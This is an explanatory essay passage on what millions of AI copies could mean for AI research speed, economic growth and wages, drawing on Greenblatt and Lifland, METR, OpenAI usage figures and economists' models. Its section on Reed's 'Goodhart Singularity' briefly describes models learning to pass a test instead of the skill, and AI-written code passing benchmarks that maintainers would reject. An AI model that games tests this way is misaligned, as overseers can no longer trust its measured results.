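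The drawback of this uniformity is that every copy has the same weaknesses. Suppose the average tax inspector finds 70% of the false claims in tax returns and the best finds 90%. Replacing 1,000 inspectors with copies of the best would cut the share of missed claims from 30% to 10%. But if the copies all miss one kind of fraud, anyone who discovers this can use that fraud on every return. With human inspectors, the same fraud would fail whenever a return reached someone who recognized it.

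New copies can start with everything an experienced copy knows, and copies could also learn directly from each other's later work. In his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt describes a method he credits to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A million copies each do different work and calculate how the model's parameters should change based on what happened. A central server then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. If the copies work at human speed, they gain a million days of experience in one day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500.

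The million-copy figure comes from his forecast of 1.8 million years of thinking, which works out to at least 1.5 million copies if training takes at most 1.2 years. He also expected the averaging to work at this scale because developers already combine millions of pieces of data in a single training step.

A million days of work done in parallel are not equivalent to a 2,500-year career. A million copies that each spend a day answering customers will together see almost every kind of complaint, many of them thousands of times, but no copy will see how a decision turns out five years later. Working in parallel would be best for skills that people can practise in a day, and for events that one worker might meet once in a lifetime.

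Current systems do only part of this. Reinforcement learning uses many copies' attempts to update the parameters that all later copies share. But a released model's parameters usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. If one copy finds a recurring error in a supplier's invoices, the others won't have that information unless it leaves a note that they read.

Sharing notes does help copies of a model. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies through a shared store of findings and gave them 100 difficult web searches. As the team grew, the copies spent less effort exploring and more using what others had found. Each copy's own work stopped improving at about five copies, but the team's combined answers kept improving up to eight. Notes and shared parameters can both spread mistakes as easily as knowledge, and any flaw in a model's values will also be present in every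 office that relies on it.

### Can operators make copies more varied?

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. In one, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and in another, to avoid the metaphor most models would give. By their measures of wording and meaning, the answers became much more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The share of answers they couldn't classify also roughly doubled, so part of the added variety may have been vagueness.

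Different roles may help more on tasks that need several kinds of information. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared teams of identical agents with teams whose members had different roles or used different models. Both types of team had the same computing power, but the mixed teams recovered more of the information that the task required. In the paper's mathematical model, each additional independent source still adds less than the one before. The role experiments used three small models, so larger models may respond differently.

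The evidence for using different models appears to conflict. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing three small models from different developers raised the limit on variety; changing how the agents communicated did not. But Kohli's nine models, which came from seven developers, were worth only about two votes, and the last four added 0.2 of a vote. Giving more weight to the more accurate models closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

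These findings are compatible because different models make somewhat different mistakes, but a vote loses much of the benefit when weaker models outvote the best one. Checking the answers could recover that benefit. For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. An operator who can test answers therefore has reason to try several models, but one who has to rely on a vote may do better with the best model alone.

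Where no test exists, people can still use disagreement between models to find the questions that need their attention. The finance ministry could ask models from several developers which banks would fail in a recession and have officials study every bank on which the answers differ. Agreement would be less informative. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

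## How much faster would AI research go with a very large automated workforce?

Forecasters pay special attention to AI research as a job for millions of copies of an AI, because success would also make the copies better. Researchers think of changes to a model or its training, write the code, run experiments to see what helps, and build the best changes into the next large model. Copies can do the thinking and the coding, but the experiments need chips, which the copies also need to run.

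### Three companies with the same computing power

Aschenbrenner guessed that a million times more research effort would make progress about ten times faster. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) also consider how much slower research would be with less effort. They imagine three companies, each with as much computing power as 10 million H100 chips supply in a year.

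| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at such a company | All world-class |
| Time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Person-years of work | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| H100-years per person-year | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that each AI researcher needs about ten H100s, so the whole workforce would use a fifth of the company's chips.

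Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times faster than SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much available time as NormalCorp, the same ratio as between NormalCorp and SlowCorp, so it should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times faster. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to believe that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or explain why losing labor slows progress much more than adding labor speeds it up.

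The number of staff changes by a factor of 5 in one direction and 50 in the other. This allows for duplicated work and coordination, which the parallelisation exponent λ measures. Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers are equivalent to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger:

(4,000 / 800)^0.7 ≈ 3.1

(200,000 / 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Each change in staff thus changes useful effort about threefold. Combined with the 50-fold change in speed, this gives AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's useful effort, before counting the higher quality of its researchers. If that makes progress 20 times faster, the rate of progress grows roughly as effort to the power 0.6.

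The 20-fold figure applies only to better algorithms and training methods, because the three companies have the same chips. Greenblatt and Lifland also expect each further improvement to be harder to find. They conclude only that a company like AutomatedCorp would probably make at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in its first year.

To defend the symmetry, they imagine aliens who have as many chips as people do, but who think 50 times more slowly and have only median researchers. An ordinary human company would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. The aliens could argue that extra labor would hardly help, but they would be wrong if SlowCorp really is much worse than NormalCorp. Unless people know something specific about their own position, they have no better reason than the aliens to think that more labor stops helping just above their own level.

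Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the two changes differ in some ways. People can barely start a project in a week, so SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that don't apply in reverse. The best few researchers may also matter most. SlowCorp has lost them, and the thousands more that AutomatedCorp gains may add less than the first few did.

### Would the company run out of experiments?

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a similar case. Each employee would get 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labor. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that they guessed progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

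The researchers also suggested ways to learn more from the same chips. AI copies could watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early. They could also catch subtle mistakes, including experiments that answer the wrong question, and focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. The five researchers disagreed about how much this would help. The interviewers chose them from their professional contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

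Greenblatt and Lifland compare the worry about chips to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would harvest far less, but a hundred times the water on the same land would hardly increase the harvest. They doubt that AI research is so close to such a limit, because the computing power available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and researchers kept finding good uses for it.

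But the leading models grew too. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of those models, the number of useful experiments may have risen very little. Suppose NormalCorp's largest training run takes a quarter of its computing power for the year, and half of its computing power goes to experiments that are each a hundredth the size of that run. It can then do 200 such experiments a year, and AutomatedCorp can do no more. NormalCorp has 20 person-years of work to put into each experiment, while AutomatedCorp has 50,000. To speed up research 20-fold, AutomatedCorp would have to use its extra labor to make each experiment about 20 times as useful, or to find smaller experiments that work as well.

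Small experiments can't always replace large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 but might not improve the much weaker GPT-2. But many discoveries made with small models also work in large ones. Companies still use the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, although the first transformers were tiny by today's standards.

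AutomatedCorp could also build smaller models. If its largest training run were a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many experiments close to that size. If algorithms normally improve five- or sixfold a year, making up for the smaller run would take about four years at that pace, or less than three months at 20 times that pace. The limit on large experiments would then only delay AutomatedCorp, provided that its discoveries also worked at the larger scale when needed.

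The comparison with SlowCorp has a different weakness: its methods don't suit its resources. SlowCorp has 650,000 H100s per researcher, but AI companies developed their methods with a few thousand per researcher. A leading model normally takes months to train, so SlowCorp could not finish one in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore that difficulty, but much of SlowCorp's apparent failure comes from such mismatches. If labor had always been this scarce, companies would have automated more of their experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. A SlowCorp in that world would do much better, so losing labor may slow research less than tenfold. The symmetry argument would then support a smaller speed-up too.

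### How well can labor replace computing power?

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. If σ is below 1, extra labor helps, but progress cannot exceed a ceiling set by the chips. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. If labor and chips start out equally important, multiplying effective labor by 160 and leaving the chips unchanged gives

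speed-up = (½ × 160^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up from 160 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No speed-up |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 6 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 13 times | No ceiling |
| 1.2 | 21 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 47 times | No ceiling |

Greenblatt's 20-fold guess corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.2 on these assumptions. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in 2025 from data on four AI companies. Using total research computing power, they found labor could replace chips quite easily, with an elasticity well above 1, but the elasticity was close to zero when they measured computing power relative to the size of leading models. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments are useful. Four companies provide too little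 data to show which is right.

### Would faster research make AI better at everything?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even much faster AI research would not soon make AI good at most other work. Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers have left behind a huge supply of their actual work in the form of code, but for running a company or negotiating with an armed group, there is mostly commentary. An isolated company could write a test of such skills and train its models to pass it, but would not know whether the models had learned the skill or only the test. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

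Even in programming, work that passes automatic tests may not be good enough to use. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests.

One reply is that automated researchers could invent a better way to learn, so that later AIs could pick up new jobs quickly while doing them. Reed answers that the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to test whether the new method worked. This is a good reason to doubt that a sealed data centre could produce an AI that is better than people at everything. It matters less for a company whose millions of customers use its models on real problems every day. Even for such a company, some results, such as whether a business plan succeeds, would take years to arrive.

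Reed's objection also leaves open how fast AI research itself could go. Researchers can quickly check whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but they need more judgement to decide which questions are worth asking. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based at Princeton, describes a 2026 test of that judgement. The team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts.

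The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. More money or copies might not have helped agents that stopped so early. But there were only two cases, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach and knew that an AI had written the papers.

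### What OpenAI and Google reported in 2026

In a September report on how much its researchers use agents, OpenAI counted the agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computer systems.

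By October, agent time had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Median use had risen to $2,400 a day, and the top tenth of users spent about $23,000 or more. These figures imply an average of at least $3,260, or about $70 per hour of agent work. That is similar to an engineer's pay, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices.

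An agent-workday measures time, not results. The 5.7 workdays equal two agents running day and night. If the agents work five times as fast as people, each researcher has the equivalent of about 28 assistants, compared with 2,500 in the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. The 2026 figures therefore cover only the beginning of the change in the thought experiment.

OpenAI's agents also still fail at many tasks. In October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, twice the share in March. OpenAI found that they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the improvement may not come only from better models.

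OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, then as a rough estimate, the agents make each person 1.7 times as productive. The answers also suggest that these researchers value computing power more than staff, since they would give up a smaller share of it for the same benefit.

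An incident in August supports the same conclusion. New security rules forced OpenAI to cut the chips assigned to its Astra models by 59%. Within a week, researchers had moved other work onto most of the freed chips, replacing about 85% of the lost use. They had many other experiments to run, so they were probably short of chips.

These figures describe the work that goes into research, but iXBT also gives a measure of its results. On OpenAI's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two versions of the index may not be comparable, and most of the period came before the surge in agent use.

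In September, OpenAI warned that the pace of its overall progress would probably increase less than its measures of activity. As agents take over more tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than before, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

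Google's leaders also say that AI is helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said on October 14 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next 12 months. Such remarks are weaker evidence than a measured rate of progress. Heavy use of AI also need not mean faster progress, because if each advance takes more work than the last, a company may need more and more AI help just to keep up its old pace.

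### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

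Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive. If half of earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better methods, methods must improve 2.4 times as fast for AI's help with them to raise the overall pace to 1.7 times. But if research speed grows with effort to the power 0.6, as Greenblatt's guess implies, 12 times the effort should make methods improve 4.4 times as fast.

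The staff may have overestimated, or extra labor may help less than Greenblatt thinks. Timing also matters, because for most of the year the staff had weaker models than the one they rated in October. METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, partly because it comes from quick, informal polls of employees.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons why METR's own estimate is also uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

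Outsiders cannot check most of the best evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published version. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much."

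### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

METR's findings changed forecasts within days. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define it as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028.

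In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

Lifland and colleagues checked the date with several simple methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line puts a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027 or earlier, even if automation causes no further acceleration. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity points to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May made the dates later.

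Several of the methods rely on the same data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. If AI is actually speeding up progress by a factor closer to 1.3 than 1.7, the full model would give later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that progress is accelerating but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### How companies could settle the question

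Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of labor and computing power using company-wide records, because AI companies have been adding both. A company could separate them by randomly dividing similar research teams into four groups. One would continue as before, one would get ten times as many agents, one would get ten times the computing power for experiments, and one would get both. After six months, the company would test each group's discoveries on a large model. If extra agents helped only the group that also had extra computing power, computing power would be the main limit. If they helped about as much without it, Greenblatt's estimate would look more plausible.

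AI companies might be able to settle the dispute about small experiments without new research, because they already have records of ideas they tested at several sizes. They could publish how often the best idea at a thousandth of full scale was still among the best at full scale, without revealing what the ideas were.

To test Reed's objection, evaluators could compare benchmark gains with results on work that the models could not have practised. They could also repeat the Princeton team's test on dozens of unpublished papers, with reviewers who did not know which versions came from an AI. If benchmark scores kept rising twice as fast while reviewers still rejected the papers, the acceleration would be limited to tasks that a computer can score.

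## What would millions of AI workers do to the economy?

AI companies employ so few people that automating their work would directly change very little of the economy. Epoch AI sets out the argument for a bigger effect, that AI workers could make whole economies grow many times faster. A shortage of labor limits how much an economy can produce, and no country can double its population in a year, but the number of AI chips can double that quickly and recently has. If AI could do all the work people do, the workforce could grow much faster than it does now, and output could grow with it.

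Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025, which is about 0.2% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If the number of digital workers doubled every year, it would pass 3.5 billion after nine years.

### Doubling the workforce

A common formula for a country's output is

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where L is labor, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and A is the level of technology. The exponent of 0.6 is roughly right for the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. If AI can do every task, L is the number of people plus the number of human-equivalent AI workers. Doubling L makes output 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as large. If investors also double the capital, output doubles. A larger economy can pay for more research too, and with better technology output more than doubles. That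 extra gain could make growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

If AI can do only some tasks, adding more AI workers can eventually stop increasing output. Suppose a building company employs 50 people in its office and 50 on its sites, and every house needs equal amounts of both kinds of work. The company doubles its workforce by adding 100 AI workers that can do only office work. If the office staff retrain as builders, and the company buys enough materials and tools, it can build twice as many houses, just as if AI could do everything. But if the company doubles its workforce again by adding 200 more AI workers, it can't build any more houses, because all 100 people are already working on the sites.

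### Weak links

Now suppose AI does 90% of the company's work at almost no cost, leaving only the work that ten of its 100 people used to do. If all 100 can do that work, the company builds ten times as many houses, but it can't build more than that, however many AI workers it adds. If only the original ten have the skills for it, output doesn't rise at all.

This is Amdahl's law applied to a business. Economists call the remaining tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits the output of the whole chain. Even with a tenfold limit on output, the economy could change enormously. At 2% growth a year, an economy takes 116 years to become ten times as large. If AI brought the same increase in 20 years, growth would average 12% a year.

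Most work is less rigid than in this example. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, allow for this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, applied here to tasks instead of to labor and chips. If AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income that went to those tasks. The table gives the results for three values of s. Jones and Tonetti studied software and cognitive work, by which they mean anything a person could do remotely on a computer.

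| Elasticity σ | Software (2% of the economy) | All cognitive work (a third) | 90% of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, even unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only about 19% larger. The gain is small partly because the formula assumes displaced workers don't take other jobs. In their example, half of all labor does cognitive work and half does other work. If all the cognitive workers moved to other work and did equally well there, output would rise by about 48%, even with no new capital. Few accountants could become electricians in a year, so the smaller figure is more realistic at first.

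To estimate how automation affected past growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took them over. They concluded that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. By their account, US business productivity would have grown 87% less after 1950 if machines had taken over no more tasks, so giving machines new tasks contributed far more to that growth than improving them at the tasks they already had.

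The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, the minimum gap between machines and people in US business as a whole falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti also project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

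In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks economists expect slower growth than AI researchers largely because economists treat such bottlenecks as serious. The timing of automation matters as much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because AI will take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. A model based on the past can't rule this out, but it does give a reason to watch how many kinds of work AI can do, since cheaper AI at the same tasks soon stops adding much to growth.

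Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI more than the harms. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that an AI superhuman only at software could still help a criminal hack the financial system, because breaking one link is enough to damage the chain.

### What would geniuses add to research?

Benjamin Jones applied similar reasoning to Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence". In his model, a laboratory spends two-thirds of its budget on people and one-third on machines and other inputs. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a value taken from a study of how research teams' results varied with their members' ability. If AI became infinitely good at the tasks machines already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If it also took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would go four times as fast, and at 90% of them, 225 times as fast.

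These gains are larger than Jones and Tonetti's partly because the laboratory can move its money to the tasks AI can't do. Even so, in this model a country of geniuses could not speed up research tenfold if more than about half of the human tasks had to happen outside a computer. The likely gain is therefore larger in a field like mathematics, which is almost entirely thinking, than in one like particle physics, which needs accelerators.

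Faster research in a few fields would also raise living standards less than one might expect from its pace, because the economy needs progress in many fields at once, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". But a modest acceleration would matter over time. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be almost 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

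Many problems do not need a genius at all. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, ask which ones a manager should give to the few experts who can create new knowledge. They place questions along a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, so their answers become less reliable with distance d. Geniuses can find an exact answer to any question, but finding it costs more the farther it is from what they know. The value of an answer is

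routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero beyond distance q

genius: 1 − ηd²

where η measures how costly it is to create new knowledge. The table uses q = 0.25, with η = 2 for human geniuses and η = 3 for slightly less efficient AI ones.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

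Without AI, the manager should send the human geniuses to questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers stop being useful but a genius can still answer easily. In a hospital, these might be cases slightly too unusual for a junior doctor. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, they can take those cases, and the human geniuses should move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is largest.

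At first, the hospital might not give AI its junior doctors' cases. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) writes that until companies reorganise, genius-level AI has only a small set of frontier problems to work on, so it competes mainly with human geniuses and affects routine workers less. Once the hospital changes its rules, AI takes the easy cases as well, because in the model, any AI good enough to be useful on the most distant questions also does better than routine workers on all of theirs.

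That result depends on AI geniuses being unlimited and free, apart from the effort of each answer. If AI were expensive, the hospital would have good reason to keep junior doctors for ordinary infections, where a genius adds little. The model also leaves out physical work, so it is a better guide to dividing up diagnoses than to running a ward.

### Research or ordinary work?

In an Epoch AI article on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its economic value outside research. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to public and private research and development. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. US employers also spend about 20 times as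 much on all labor as on research labor.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science before it automates ordinary work. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in an official description of a medical scientist's job need only abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job would have most of the skills needed for many other jobs, so they expect AI to have automated a large share of those jobs by then.

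The accounting probably gives research too little credit. A factory that replaces its old machines with better ones counts as having more capital, but someone had to invent the better machines. Without new inventions, adding more of the same equipment would bring smaller and smaller gains. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that influential work by Bloom and colleagues implies a larger role for research, but they think its assumption that research drives all growth in technology is unsupported. Even under that assumption, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output only about half as much as the same percentage increase in labor. Economic output also excludes much of the value people would place on a cure for cancer.

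Their critics have a better case on which work AI would automate first, at least for AI research. AI researchers earn high salaries, so an employer would pay for expensive AI to do their work before using it to answer customers' emails. Research also tolerates failed attempts better than surgery, where a mistake can be fatal, because one good idea can make up for many bad ones. And AI companies know their own work well, hold detailed records of it, and need few permits to automate it.

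METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress in 2026, while the wider economy showed no comparable acceleration. This supports the critics, but it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, whose claim about the order concerns full automation of research, which no company has achieved. They may also still be right about where most of the value will come from, because an AI that improves quickly through automated research still has to do useful work before it adds much to the economy.

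### What happens to wages

AI can raise a worker's pay while it does only part of the job. Suppose an accountancy firm pays its accountants $60 an hour and charges $120 for a tax return. Each return takes one hour of checking documents and one hour of giving advice. If AI takes over the checking for $2 per return and the price stays the same, the accountant's remaining hour is worth up to $118.

Whether accountants get the extra money depends on demand. If customers want twice as many returns, the firm needs all its accountants and may have to pay them more to keep them. If demand stays the same, it needs only half of them, and competition for the remaining jobs pushes pay down. Pay also falls if people who have lost other jobs to AI can easily learn to give tax advice. Wages are therefore most likely to rise where AI does tasks that complement a worker's own, demand is growing, and few other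 people can do the remaining work.

Once AI can do all of an accountant's work, including giving advice, the cost of computing limits what accountants are paid. Suppose a chip that rents for $2 an hour takes five hours to match one hour of an accountant's work. Employers then don't need to pay an accountant more than $10 an hour. If better software cuts the five hours to one, the limit falls to $2. It would return to $10 only if competition for chips raised the rent to $10 an hour.

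*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can eventually do all work and computing power keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which an economy does not need more of to grow. In the model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Some supplementary jobs may still be done only by people, but these pay less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, because employers would automate any that paid more.

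Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because a chip that replaces an accountant can't do other work at the same time. Each person's wage settles at a level set by the value of the computing their work saves. The average wage is higher than before AI could do everything, although some people may earn less. This gain resembles the gain from trading with a foreign country. People could always go on producing for one another as before, so they should trade with AI only if they gain on average.

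This reasoning is weaker if AI and people need the same scarce resources. A town can't keep feeding itself as before if data centers and robot factories outbid its farmers for land and electricity. Restrepo treats computing power and energy as a single growing resource and doesn't model a fixed supply of land. He also assumes that enough computing can make up for the absence of a human. If patients insist on a human therapist at any price, this limit on pay doesn't apply to therapists.

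Even if wages rise, labor's share of income can shrink towards zero. In Restrepo's model, that share can be no larger than

human computing / (human computing + machine computing)

where human computing is the amount needed to replicate everyone's work. If machines had 99 times as much, workers would receive at most 1% of national income, and most of the rest would go to the owners of computing power. How most people fared would then depend partly on who owned the chips and how governments taxed them.

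### The record so far

In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and only slightly above the 1.9% average from 1988 to 2022. The measure counts only hours that people work, so if AI agents were adding much output, output per hour should be rising quickly.

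A large gain in one occupation can still be hard to detect in such an average. Suppose AI doubled the output of the software industry, which makes up about 2% of the economy. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, total output would rise by about 0.7%. Spread over three years, that would add less than a quarter of a percentage point a year, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide.

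In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative but expect how quickly people and organisations change to limit its effects more than AI's abilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as independent, superintelligent beings.

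For example, if an insurer's AI assesses a claim in a minute but a manager still has to approve each one, customers get paid only as fast as managers can approve claims, and buying more AI doesn't help. The insurer has to decide which claims can go through without approval, who is responsible for mistakes, and what the managers should do instead. The hours employees spend on these changes count in the statistics but may add nothing to output, so productivity can stay flat, or even fall, while a company prepares to use AI well.

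For this reason, slow growth in 2026 is weak evidence about what AI can do, or about how fast the economy will grow once companies have adapted. It is stronger evidence against forecasts that capable AI would transform the economy almost immediately. New companies may adapt faster because they have no old procedures to replace, but an insurer built around AI would still need a licence and customers who trust it.

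Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these obstacles as permanent. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to accept the results. People can also keep resisting a technology after they no longer have a good reason to. Kapoor and colleagues say this is happening with self-driving cars, which still face opposition despite being safer than human drivers.

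## What would millions of AI workers change for governments and military power?

Companies may need years to find work for millions of AI copies, but intelligence agencies already have some of that work. They collect far more messages, images and recordings than their staff can review.

### Reading a billion messages a day

Suppose an agency intercepts a billion messages a day, each 200 tokens, or about 150 words. An analyst who reads 240 words a minute, slightly slower than normal to judge what matters, needs 37.5 seconds per message. The agency would need 1.3 million analysts on duty every day, and would have to employ about 1.9 million to cover weekends and holidays.

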